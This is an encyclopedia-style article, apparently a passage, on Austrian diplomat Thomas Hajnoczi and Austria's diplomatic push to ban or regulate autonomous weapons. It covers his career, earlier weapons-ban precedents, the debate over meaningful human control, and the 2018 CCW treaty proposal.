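# Thomas Hajnoczi and Austria's push to ban autonomous weapons

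## Hajnoczi's career and Austria's record of weapons bans

Thomas Hajnoczi (born 22 August 1955) is a retired Austrian diplomat who worked on disarmament for much of a career that began in 1978. He was ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva from 2013 to 2017, then headed the foreign ministry's disarmament department in Vienna until 2020. In those years governments began discussing autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Austria came to demand a treaty against them, and in 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in formally requesting negotiations on one.

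Hajnoczi argued for that position in public. In October 2018 The New York Times ended an article on the prospects of a ban with his objection that a machine has no "measure of moral judgment or mercy", according to *UN head calls for a ban* by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. His role in making the policy is less clear, because many Austrian statements name no speaker. But he had experience that few ambassadors had, having chaired the first international meeting on the text of the mine ban and led Austria's delegation to the talks on a nuclear weapons ban. Austria's campaign on autonomous weapons borrows heavily from both bans.

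### From Vienna to Geneva and back

UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to Director-General*, a press notice from 2013, gives the fullest outline of Hajnoczi's earlier career. He took a doctorate in law at the University of Vienna and joined the foreign ministry in 1978, where his first job was in disarmament. He was then posted to Budapest and Oslo, and spent three years in the ministry's department for international organisations. From 1989 to 1994 he was deputy head of Austria's mission to the UN in New York. After a posting in Guatemala he returned to Vienna to run the department for disarmament and nuclear affairs, presumably the post he held during the mine ban talks of 1997. He was ambassador to Norway from 1999 to 2003, the ministry's director for international security policy from 2003 to 2008, and ambassador to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg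 from January 2009. He moved to Geneva in April 2013.

Hajnoczi left Geneva at the end of 2017. That December, still Austria's ambassador there, he presided over the annual meeting of the mine ban's member states. His successor, Elisabeth Tichy-Fisslberger, presented her credentials the same month, according to UN Geneva's notice of her arrival (2017). He probably took over the disarmament department in Vienna around the start of 2018. The post was free because Alexander Kmentt, another architect of the nuclear ban, had left it in 2016 and did not return until 2021, according to UN Geneva's notice of Kmentt's arrival (2025). International Gender Champions' *Thomas Hajnoczi* lists Hajnoczi as head of the department and former ambassador in Geneva, and he was speaking for Austria in New York by 8 October 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2018*.

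Hajnoczi retired from the ministry in October 2020 and on 1 January 2021 became an adviser to Mayors for Peace, a network of cities that seeks to eliminate nuclear weapons, as Mizukawa reported in *Thomas Hajnoczi, who led establishment of nuclear ban treaty* (2020). The European Leadership Network's profile *Thomas Hajnoczi* lists him as chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to limit missile exports, from 2020 to 2021.

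### The forum and its vocabulary

The dispute over autonomous weapons has taken place mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The convention itself sets only general rules. The prohibitions are in attached protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, or lasers designed to blind. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which. The parties can add protocols to cover new weapons. They meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years.

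The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which in practice means that a decision passes only if none of them objects. This rule is a large part of the forum's appeal to the main military powers, since nobody can outvote them. But one objection is also enough to stop a protocol or the talks that might lead to one. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament in New York, decides by majority vote. A majority there can call for a treaty and even convene negotiations, but it cannot make any state join.

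Much of the argument in Geneva has therefore been about mandates. A negotiating mandate instructs a body to draft an agreement; without one, the body can only hold discussions. Since 2017 the CCW has dealt with autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the parties. Austria wanted the group to negotiate a treaty or protocol, which would legally bind the states that joined it, unlike a political declaration or code of conduct.

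The dispute is about a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and using force against it. Austria wants those functions to stay under meaningful human control, so that a person understands, directs and can answer for each use of force. The podcast *UN Treaty on Nuclear Weapons* credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36. Its meaning is still disputed. Human Rights Watch (2018), speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, equates requiring such control with prohibiting the weapons, provided the control is "truly meaningful". A government with a looser idea of control could accept the phrase and keep most of its programmes. Many supporters of a treaty now favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

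Two pieces of existing law recur in the debate. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before they strike. Where no treaty applies, the Martens clause keeps people in war under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. In its *Review of the potential military applications of related technologies* (March 2019), Austria welcomed the attention that the expert group's chair was giving to both.

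### Mines

Cold War arms control was largely a bargain between the states that owned the weapons, and it aimed at stability between them. Supporters of humanitarian disarmament seek to ban or limit a weapon because of the harm it does to people, if necessary without the states that hold the most of it. Austria learned to pursue such measures in roughly the same steps each time. It gathered evidence of the harm with campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), tried the established forum, and went elsewhere when states there could not reach consensus.

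Austria's record of weapons bans begins with anti-personnel mines. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was recording 30,000 victims a year. The CCW already had a protocol on mines, and in 1995 its parties met in Vienna to strengthen it. According to Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, those talks dealt mainly with how armies use mines and with technical specifications. The parties resumed talks in January 1996 but still could not agree. That April, according to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, Werner Ehrlich, who represented Austria at the talks, sketched a different treaty out of frustration. His draft banned all use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the mines, and gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five to clear their minefields.

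In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged a conference in Ottawa to conclude a ban on anti-personnel mines within a year. By November, Austria had circulated a draft treaty through its embassies, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's history, *Adoption of the Convention*. In December, the UN General Assembly backed the aim of a treaty by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. Hajnoczi chaired the meeting on the draft in Vienna on 12–14 February 1997. Representatives of 111 governments attended, according to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*.

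Many states strongly opposed the text, which sent Austria "back to the drawing board", according to Walkling's *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997). The governments also disagreed about what sort of treaty they were writing. Some held that no ban would work without detailed verification, while others replied that the agreement was humanitarian and needed a clear norm above all. Germany held a separate meeting on the question in April, but the governments remained divided.

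Austria finished a new draft by mid-May. In June 154 states came to Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration that accepted the Austrian text as a basis for negotiation. A conference in Oslo adopted the convention on 18 September 1997, less than a year after Axworthy's challenge, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States had asked for exceptions in Oslo, did not get them and did not join. Maresca (2009), in *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, confirms that the Austrian draft formed the basis of the treaty. Although the Vienna draft and the two after it offered nothing to survivors, the final text was the first multilateral arms control treaty to address the needs of a weapon's victims.

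The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's history calls Hajnoczi "a central figure throughout the Ottawa Process", though several people, including Ehrlich, share credit for the text. The member states elected him president in Santiago on 1 December 2016, according to the convention's page on its *Sixteenth Meeting of the States Parties*, and he held the office through the twentieth anniversary year.

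### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Austria asked the CCW outright for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode remain dangerous, much as mines do. In October 2006, a month before the Third Review Conference, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden submitted a paper proposing that the conference set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts to negotiate a binding instrument on the humanitarian concerns that cluster munitions raise. Human Rights Watch reprinted the paper's single sentence of operative text in *Appendix I. Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. Twenty more states, including Germany and Italy, formally supported the proposal.

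The conference did not agree. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and in May 2008 they adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Hajnoczi was director for international security policy in Vienna when Austria co-sponsored the paper, but the paper names no officials and his part in it is unknown. After the convention's members adopted a declaration in Dubrovnik in 2015, he wrote to the chair that it was important to condemn any use of cluster munitions "by any actor", which includes states that never signed. The 2006 paper is also the closest precedent for the request that Austria, Brazil and Chile made to the same forum twelve years later.

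The nuclear ban was the most extreme use of the method, because every state that owned the weapon refused to take part. The established forum was the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that also works by consensus. It has produced nothing of substance since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, as Eberl complained for Austria in a *Statement by the Republic of Austria* (2025). Governments that wanted a ban built their case at three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, the last in Vienna. Medact, a British organisation of health workers, credits Hajnoczi with a prominent role in that initiative. The General Assembly then voted by majority to convene negotiations.

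Hajnoczi led the Austrian delegation at the 2017 conference in New York that adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Austria was a vice-chair of the conference. Mizukawa credits Hajnoczi with a central role in the treaty's adoption and says he appealed to other countries to include the word "hibakusha", the Japanese term for survivors of the atomic bombings, in the preamble. On 7 July, 122 states adopted the treaty. Arms Control Law's *Friend or Foe* (2018) recounts that France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected the same day that it risked undermining the international security architecture.

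According to Abe, a former head of UN disarmament affairs, opponents also argued that nuclear disarmament can only proceed step by step, and that moving straight to a ban draws attention away from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Hajnoczi replied in *The Relationship between the NPT and the TPNW* (2020) that the negotiators had taken great care to make the two treaties compatible, and that the new one strengthens the old. The ban treaty's preamble supports him on the legal point, since it calls the older treaty the cornerstone of nuclear disarmament, but it can't settle whether the ban draws political effort away from that treaty.

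### What a ban does to states that refuse it

The obvious objection to all three treaties is that the states that matter most have not joined them. China did not attend the 1997 Vienna meeting, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan remain outside the mine ban. Supporters of the ban expected some states to stay out. The Acronym Institute reported that at the close of the Vienna meeting, a Belgian ambassador called it unrealistic to expect a universal treaty from the start.

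Austria replies that a ban stigmatises a weapon even for governments that never sign. Hajnoczi made this argument several times, most fully in *High Level Opening Segment* (2017), a speech he delivered for Austria's foreign minister that December. He said that use of mines had fallen sharply over two decades, international trade in them had practically ceased, and member states had destroyed over 53 million. In *Agenda Item 7 a) Universalisation* (2019), he counted seven states outside the convention with moratoria on use and production, and only one state that had used mines in 2018. He called this respect for the norm "often tacit" and wanted states to turn it into a legal obligation.

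The record on mines is good evidence, though the treaty's effect cannot be separated from that of the weapon's modest military value, which made mines fairly easy to give up. Armed groups have also kept laying improvised mines, as both speeches acknowledge. And the norm has weakened under threat of war. In *General Exchange of Views* (2013), Hajnoczi welcomed Poland's accession, which had brought every member of the European Union into the treaty. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of concerns about Russia. Privitelli (2025), who directs a demining centre in Geneva, spoke that June of "unprecedented political and financial pressure" on the convention. The evidence from nuclear weapons is much weaker, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. A weapon that its owners consider decisive is harder to stigmatize than one they can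 replace, and several governments consider autonomous weapons decisive.

Hajnoczi is not known to have argued directly from nuclear weapons to autonomous ones. He came closest on 17 October 2018, at an event in New York that he co-chaired with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association warned there that autonomous weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war by upsetting mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate. According to a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Hajnoczi remarked at the close that the event had shown how security issues were interlinked. He may have had Klare's point in mind, but this is not stated in the summary.

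In his opening remarks that day, Hajnoczi said of autonomous weapons that "once they are introduced onto the battlefield, it might be too late". The campaigns against mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons could all begin with survivors. Austria was now asking governments to act before there was a comparable record of harm, so it had to base its case on something other than the number of people injured.

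## The case for human control, 2014 to 2017

From 2014, Austria based its case on human control over the decision to kill. It asked other governments to preserve that control, but did not at first ask them to ban autonomous weapons. The records of its statements in 2014 and 2015 do not include the speakers' names.

### What Austria asked for

Governments first discussed the subject together in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on armed robots to the Human Rights Council. Austria was among the 20 states that responded. That November the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attended and took notes, and her *Report on Activities* (2014) summarised what each government said.

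On the opening day Austria said that nobody could ignore a development that was revolutionising warfare "before our eyes". It cited "serious doubts" among lawyers and roboticists that autonomous weapons could ever comply with the laws of war, and asked who would be legally responsible for them. It requested only further discussion that day. On the last day, speaking first in the closing session, Austria said that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed" and that weapons without meaningful human control violate international humanitarian law. It called on governments to freeze their current programmes and start no new ones.

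Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, describe this as a proposal for an interim moratorium on testing and development, and report that Spain and France objected. Spain thought a moratorium was premature until governments had jointly defined its scope. France feared that it would hamper civilian research, which uses the same technology. Both countries spoke on the opening day, three days before Austria made its proposal, so they were probably objecting to the general idea of a moratorium, which Heyns had already recommended. Spain's objection was reasonable, since a government can't freeze a programme without knowing which programmes count. Austria's own view on definitions is unclear. Wareham reports that Austria called the search for a common definition "premature", while Boulanin and Grip report that it hoped the meeting would produce one.

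Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan went further than a moratorium and explicitly called for a ban. Wareham's organisation was campaigning for a ban and would gladly have counted Austria as a sixth supporter, so Austria's absence from the list is good evidence that it had not called for one.

The United Nations' *List of participants* (2014) shows that Hajnoczi led the Austrian delegation when the CCW's parties met that November to decide whether to continue. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* records that Austria spoke in the general debate and again on autonomous weapons. Hajnoczi may have read one or both statements, but any of the delegation's four other members could have read them instead.

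Austria was one of five governments that submitted a paper before the second expert meeting, held in April 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* gives the title of Austria's paper as *The concept of "meaningful human control"*. On the final day Austria asked the parties to replace the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which it said "provides a more authoritative basis for the work". It wanted the group to examine national legal reviews of new weapons, the Martens clause and meaningful human control. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, names Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine as new supporters of a ban, and Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka among those who wanted to keep the option open, but does not list Austria in either group.

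Six months later, on 9 October 2015, Hajnoczi gave a short talk on the state of the Geneva discussions at a legal seminar on autonomous weapons, according to the programme published by the University of Graz. Other speakers covered military doctrine, compatibility with the law of war, and responsibility. The German title of his talk refers to the Geneva process as *Verhandlungen*, which usually means negotiations, although the parties had so far agreed only to discuss the subject. Judging by the title, he reported on the diplomacy and left the legal arguments to the professors.

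The third expert meeting followed in April 2016, and that December the CCW's Review Conference set up the formal group that Austria had requested. According to PAX's *Keeping Control*, the group's August 2017 session did not take place for financial reasons, so it first met in November. International Relations Review's *Austria in the 21st Century Oppenheimer Moment* (2024) dates Austria's call for a ban to 2018. If that is right, Austria was still asking for human control rather than a ban at all three meetings, though this is inferred from the date of the later call and not from what Austria said at them.

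The change may have been smaller than it looks. Austria said in 2014 that weapons without meaningful human control were already unlawful, so a treaty banning them would mostly write down what Austria thought the law required. But several governments shared that view of the law and still preferred to rely on existing law.

### Three reasons for one conclusion

Austria and its allies argued that a person must control a weapon's critical functions, for three main reasons. First, a machine should not decide who lives or dies, because that violates the dignity of the person it kills. Second, the rules of distinction and proportionality call for human judgement. Third, someone must be answerable for an unlawful killing. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) set out the same three arguments and use them to work out what human control would have to include.

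Austria touched on all three in 2014, though it left most of the detail to others. It also warned, as Germany did, that the weapons could weaken restraint on the use of force and that terrorists could acquire them. Those warnings concern the weapons' effects on security, and a government could accept them without holding any view about machines and moral judgement.

The three reasons are independent, so an opponent has to answer each one, but they don't support human control equally well. The argument from judgement may stop applying as machines improve, and the argument from accountability might require only that a named person be responsible. Dignity is a permanent reason for human control, but mainly over weapons aimed at people.

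### Whether a machine could obey the law better

The roboticists Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology debated each other at the 2014 meeting. Sharkey argued that decades of research had produced no reliable way for an autonomous weapon to comply with the rule of distinction. Proportionality was harder still, because there is no formula for weighing a military advantage against civilian lives and the law relies on the judgement of an experienced commander. Suchman (2016) later argued in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that nobody can apply the rule of distinction without understanding the situation they are in.

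Arkin thought this was the wrong standard, because the alternative to a robot is a human soldier. He called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that properly developed weapons could save civilian lives by behaving more ethically than soldiers can. At the same meeting, Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, pointed out that a computer will not commit rape, and Israel said it expected autonomous weapons to be more predictable and less emotional than people. Israel also suggested programming them to wait for a human whenever the situation was unclear.

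Sharkey replied that nobody can predict how such a weapon will behave in unforeseen circumstances against an enemy who adapts. He also expected the weapons to spread, and warned that nobody knew what would happen when different countries' machines met. Heather Roff, of Sharkey's organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), answered Sassòli that rape in war is often state policy. A machine's lack of anger may not prevent crimes that a state orders, since the machine may never refuse an order.

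Arkin and Austria were closer in practice than they appeared in the debate, since both accepted that the case for autonomous weapons was unproven. Arkin opposed deploying weapons that could not comply with the law, and supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian benefits were real. He opposed a ban as premature and wanted research to continue, whereas Austria wanted development to stop.

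Sharkey's point about distinction rested partly on the technology of 2014, and machines have since become much better at recognising objects. His point about proportionality holds up better, because the difficulty is deciding how much a life counts against a military gain, and better sensors do not help with that. But Israel was right that it is hard to show that a machine could never do these things, so an argument for a permanent rule needs more than these two points.

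In 2015, Greece asked what the legal basis for prohibiting autonomous weapons would be if, "for the sake of argument", they could comply fully with international humanitarian law. Greece was uncomfortable with delegating decisions over life and death to machines, but the only legal principle it could find for a ban was the Martens clause, and it doubted that such a general rule was enough.

The doubt is reasonable as a response to the claim that the weapons are already illegal. Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens clause adds to other law. The United States said in 2014 that the clause does not prohibit any weapon, while Heyns thought autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case it was written for. But governments can agree on a new prohibition without an existing one. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had used them in war, and a moral objection can be reason enough.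 Greece's question therefore does not rule out a treaty, but it means that supporters have to defend the moral objection directly.

### Dignity

According to Boulanin and Grip, Austria, Germany and Sweden all held in 2014 that it was ethically unacceptable to delegate the use of lethal force to a machine. Germany and Croatia explicitly invoked dignity. Austria later did too, and in Austria (2025) it describes its arguments from ethics and human dignity as persistent. Hajnoczi's own remark closest to this argument came after this period, in October 2018, when he spoke of machines lacking moral judgement or mercy.

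The philosopher Peter Asaro presented a fuller version of this argument at the 2014 meeting. He argued that the laws of war rest on recognising that the people about to die are human beings, and that a machine cannot consider the value of a life. On this view, the victim is wronged even if the target is lawful and the aim is perfect, because nobody has considered whether this person should die.

In 2015 Canada asked, "what about the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by autonomous weapons? If such a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. One answer is that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they reduce the total harm, much as armies may not torture prisoners to shorten a war. Someone who judges weapons only by the number of deaths they cause will not accept this, and better evidence about the weapons won't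 settle the disagreement.

Another objection is that the machine does not decide anything. The United States maintained that people set the criteria and the weapon merely matches sensor data against them. That describes the engineering fairly, but it doesn't answer Asaro's argument, because a person who tells a weapon to attack anyone matching a pattern has made a decision about a category and may never have considered the individual who matches it.

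It is harder to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon is worse than being killed by an artillery shell when the crew fires at a map reference and never sees the victim. A supporter can reply that the crew chose the place and time and could have held fire. That reply works, but it makes dignity a matter of degree, since many lawful weapons already leave little room for considering individuals.

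*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) nevertheless recommends centring the campaign on dignity and giving less weight to the weapons' failure to tell soldiers from civilians. This makes sense as an answer to Greece, because the argument from dignity would still hold if someone invented a machine that followed every rule, while a campaign based on technical failure would lose its main argument.

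### Who answers for a killing

Austria raised legal responsibility on the first day in 2014 but did not develop the point. Norway did, warning that the human role was so limited that no one could be left responsible for what the weapons did. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* explains that the difficulty arises when a weapon behaves unpredictably. If a commander launches a weapon that has passed its tests and it attacks a wedding, the commander neither intended nor expected the attack, and war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. The machine cannot stand trial, and the programmer may have written the code years earlier for another purpose.

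Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, told the meeting that this was a problem of command and control, not technology. He considered "the launching of the attack" the decisive moment and said that whoever is responsible for it, whether a commander, programmer or civilian supervisor, remains accountable under the law. Sweden added that the state remains responsible for its weapons however many people and machines share the decision.

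ICRAC replied that Marauhn's approach treats the launch as the final human decision, although autonomous weapons are designed to leave a further decision to the machine. This objection is persuasive for a weapon that searches for hours, but much less so for one that strikes within seconds. Marauhn's approach handles recklessness well, because a commander who sends an untested weapon into a city has done something wrong at the launch, but it works badly when the commander took every reasonable care. Sweden's point secures compensation at best, since a state can pay damages but can't be imprisoned.

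However, the law already accepts that armies sometimes kill civilians by honest mistake, with nobody criminally to blame. Supporters of human control therefore have to show that autonomous weapons would make such deaths much more common or make recklessness harder to prove. Both are plausible, especially with weapons whose behaviour even their makers cannot fully predict. But a rule requiring thorough testing and a named commander would address much of this concern without requiring a person to control each attack.

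### A ship and a drone

The demand for meaningful human control combines these arguments. Wareham counted 18 states that expressed interest in the concept during the opening debate of 2015.

A warship's missile defence system may have only seconds to react, so the crew switch it to automatic, and it detects fast objects heading for the ship and fires at them without human approval. That makes it autonomous by the usual definition, but hardly anyone in Geneva wanted to ban it. Norway's *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) explains that some highly automatic weapons operate within such tight limits of space and time that meaningful human control is assured. Britain said in 2015 that someone always sets the parameters when its defensive systems run in automatic mode.

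All three arguments apply to a drone that circles over a town, classifies the people below as fighters or civilians, and attacks the fighters. The drone has to determine who is taking part in the fighting and who is trying to surrender. It treats people as members of a category, and the officer who launched it an hour earlier cannot know whom it will find.

Adding an operator who approves each strike may not help. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any real sense. A drone operator with a blurred image and five seconds to decide can therefore approve every shot without having meaningful control. The test is whether people understand what the weapon will attack, and can limit where,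 when and for how long it does so. A ship's crew can meet that test without approving individual shots.

That settles the two extremes but not the cases between them. Human control is weaker if the ship's defences are left on automatic all day in a crowded strait with airliners overhead. It is stronger if the drone can attack only tanks, in an empty desert, for ten minutes. A commander or a court cannot determine from the phrase "meaningful human control" how much control is enough.

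Governments also disagreed about when people have to exercise control. Israel and the United States counted the human judgement that goes into designing, testing and deploying a weapon, so a carefully tested drone might meet their standard. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls for control over individual attacks, not only over operations as a whole. The Australian Army Research Centre lists Austria among the states that supported this stricter version in 2014. It excludes the drone and could also exclude the ship, depending on whether each missile the ship shoots down counts as a separate attack.

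In 2015 Austria asked one of the invited experts about the difference between offensive and defensive use, apparently to address cases like the ship. The distinction has limited use, because a drone guarding a base can kill people just as an attacking drone can. The kind of target matters more, and in its later proposals Austria treats weapons that target people separately.

France called the concept "too vague", and India said its doubts had "deepened" since the year before. Switzerland, though sympathetic, observed that words like "meaningful" and "adequate" mean nothing by themselves. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* goes further, arguing that nobody knows what the concept means in practice. The vagueness was useful in diplomacy because governments that could not have agreed on a list of forbidden weapons could agree that people should stay in control. It also worried some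 supporters of a ban. Article 36's *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) argued that a state should not develop or use a weapon unless it can demonstrate meaningful human control over it. Pakistan had said more bluntly in 2014 that the concept would not satisfy it as an alternative to a prohibition.

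## The 2018 treaty proposal and the powers that opposed it

On 13 April 2018, the last day of the Group of Governmental Experts' spring session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots announced that Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had joined the countries calling for a ban, raising the total from 22 to 26. Austria and others also wanted the parties to agree on a negotiating mandate at their annual meeting in November, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Austria, Brazil and Chile put this request in writing when the group met again in August.

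### The text of the proposal

The working paper has the symbol CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7, though the group's own report lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.14. It probably dates from the week of 29 August 2018. UNODA lists it under 8 April, but gives the same date to papers from both of that year's sessions. Reaching Critical Will lists it with the August papers, and Human Rights Watch spoke in favour of the proposed mandate on 29 August, the third day of the August session.

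Under the proposal's operative sentence, the parties would set up an open-ended expert group to negotiate a binding treaty or protocol "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" of autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces it in full.

Austria had co-sponsored nearly the same text on cluster munitions in 2006. The title of the United Nations' *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006) mentions only "humanitarian concerns". The 2018 title is almost identical but lists "legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns", which suits a weapon with no long record of victims. The operative sentences differ more, because the 2018 proposal specified a remedy that the 2006 sponsors had left open.

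The mandate would have obliged governments only to negotiate, but a treaty written under it would have required them to keep people in control of selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch (2016) quotes Article 36's explanation that this control covers "when, where and how weapons are used", what or whom they are used against, and their effects. On that reading, a state would have had to design its weapons and train its forces so that people could control all of these, and give up any weapon that made this impossible.

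The sentence does not contain the word "ban", and whether the treaty would have amounted to one depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Ray Acheson covered the session for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which supports a ban, and reported in *Mind the downward spiral* (2018) that most governments understood fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control. Under that definition, a duty to ensure such control would ban the weapons. Under a broader definition that covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, a weapon could remain legal if its crew limited it tightly enough, as with a warship's missile defences.

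The three governments left nearly everything else to the negotiators, including which weapons the treaty would cover, whether it would apply to development as well as use, and how compliance would be checked. They also didn't define what makes control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to do so in 2019, with a possible sixth CCW protocol in mind. Mandates normally leave such matters open, but Russia had already made the standard's vagueness one of its main objections.

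The working paper is credited to the three states, and Hajnoczi's part in drafting it is unknown, but he argued for its substance. On 27 August he told the group that human control was "a must if we want to stay within established legal and ethical frameworks", according to *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018). He wanted governments to focus on that rather than on the technicalities of autonomy. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows an unnamed man speaking for Austria at least eight times in the two days of drafting that followed.

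### The August session

Delegates from 88 states met from 27 August to recommend what the CCW should do in 2019. The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of states at the UN, called for a legally binding instrument, and so did Austria, Brazil, Mexico and other individual states. Campaigners counted these countries as a majority. Their count included countries that spoke mainly through a bloc, so it is only a rough guide to how many would have joined a treaty.

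Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any work towards new measures, binding or not, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty*. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked the mandate.

The treaty's opponents had effectively won by Wednesday evening. The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, then circulated a draft recommending another ten days of talks under the existing mandate, as Acheson reported in *New law needed now* (2018). The group still needed eight extra hours, according to ICT4Peace (2018), and finished after one in the morning on Saturday 1 September. By then delegates were mostly arguing about the report's conclusions, which many had not expected to negotiate.

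The United States and Russia argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to both ethics and human rights. The final text lists "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for the group's work, along with international law, particularly humanitarian law, but that passage does not mention human rights law. Several Latin American governments, including Brazil and Chile, rejected any reference to the "benefits" of the weapons and kept the word out of the report's ten "possible guiding principles". However, under one principle, governments should consider using the technology to uphold humanitarian law, which is much the same claim in milder language.

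The report mentions a negotiating mandate among the options, and the three governments' sentence appears near the end of an annex, just below a compromise from Germany. Germany's compromise would have kept the group discussing, but with a focus on "agreeing options for an Outcome Document". The group recommended neither the mandate nor the compromise. In November the parties cut the 2019 talks from ten days to seven because Russia insisted, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Even Australia had asked for ten days, in its *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018).

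### What each power wanted

The powers that opposed the treaty did so for different reasons. The United States wrote in its 2017 paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the law of war was already "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also from 2017, it said it saw no need for a working definition. A Pentagon directive already required senior officials to approve autonomous weapons and set technical criteria for them, but the United States said in 2015 that the directive neither encouraged nor prohibited their development.

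American officials also preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "human control", a choice they repeated in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The difference matters because a commander can judge carefully before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards.

Unlike the United States, Russia thought the talks could hardly advance without a definition of autonomous weapons. Russia (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no such weapons were in operation and governments disagreed about what they were. It wanted to confine the talks to unmanned equipment, other than ordnance, that fights "without any involvement of the operator". This definition excluded drones and the highly automated systems that armies already had. Because no existing weapon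 met it, Russia's complaint about speculation was hard to refute.

Russia's objection to the standard itself was better. It doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" human control had to be, and neither the proposal nor the group's report contains any. In a March 2019 paper, however, Russia accepted that an operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off, and wanted each state to choose its own methods.

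Israel (2019) said that human judgement "will always be an integral part of any process" involving autonomous weapons, throughout their life cycle. If that is true by definition, every weapon would already satisfy a rule requiring human judgement, so the rule would change nothing.

Britain also considered existing law sufficient, and said in March 2019 that a treaty "would not have any practical effect", as Acheson reported in *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up* (2019). But Britain was more flexible than the five opponents, and had said in August 2018 that it was open to discussing a political declaration.

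China was formally on Austria's side. In 2016 it had supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. Its position paper of April 2018 did not repeat that support, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, yet within days its delegation called for a ban. The ban concerned only the use of fully autonomous weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the five features by which China defined them. The weapon had to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once activated, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that expand its abilities. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, and the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could have joined such a ban and kept developing almost anything, so its place on the list of 26 is weak evidence that it supported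 Austria's treaty.

### The French and German declaration

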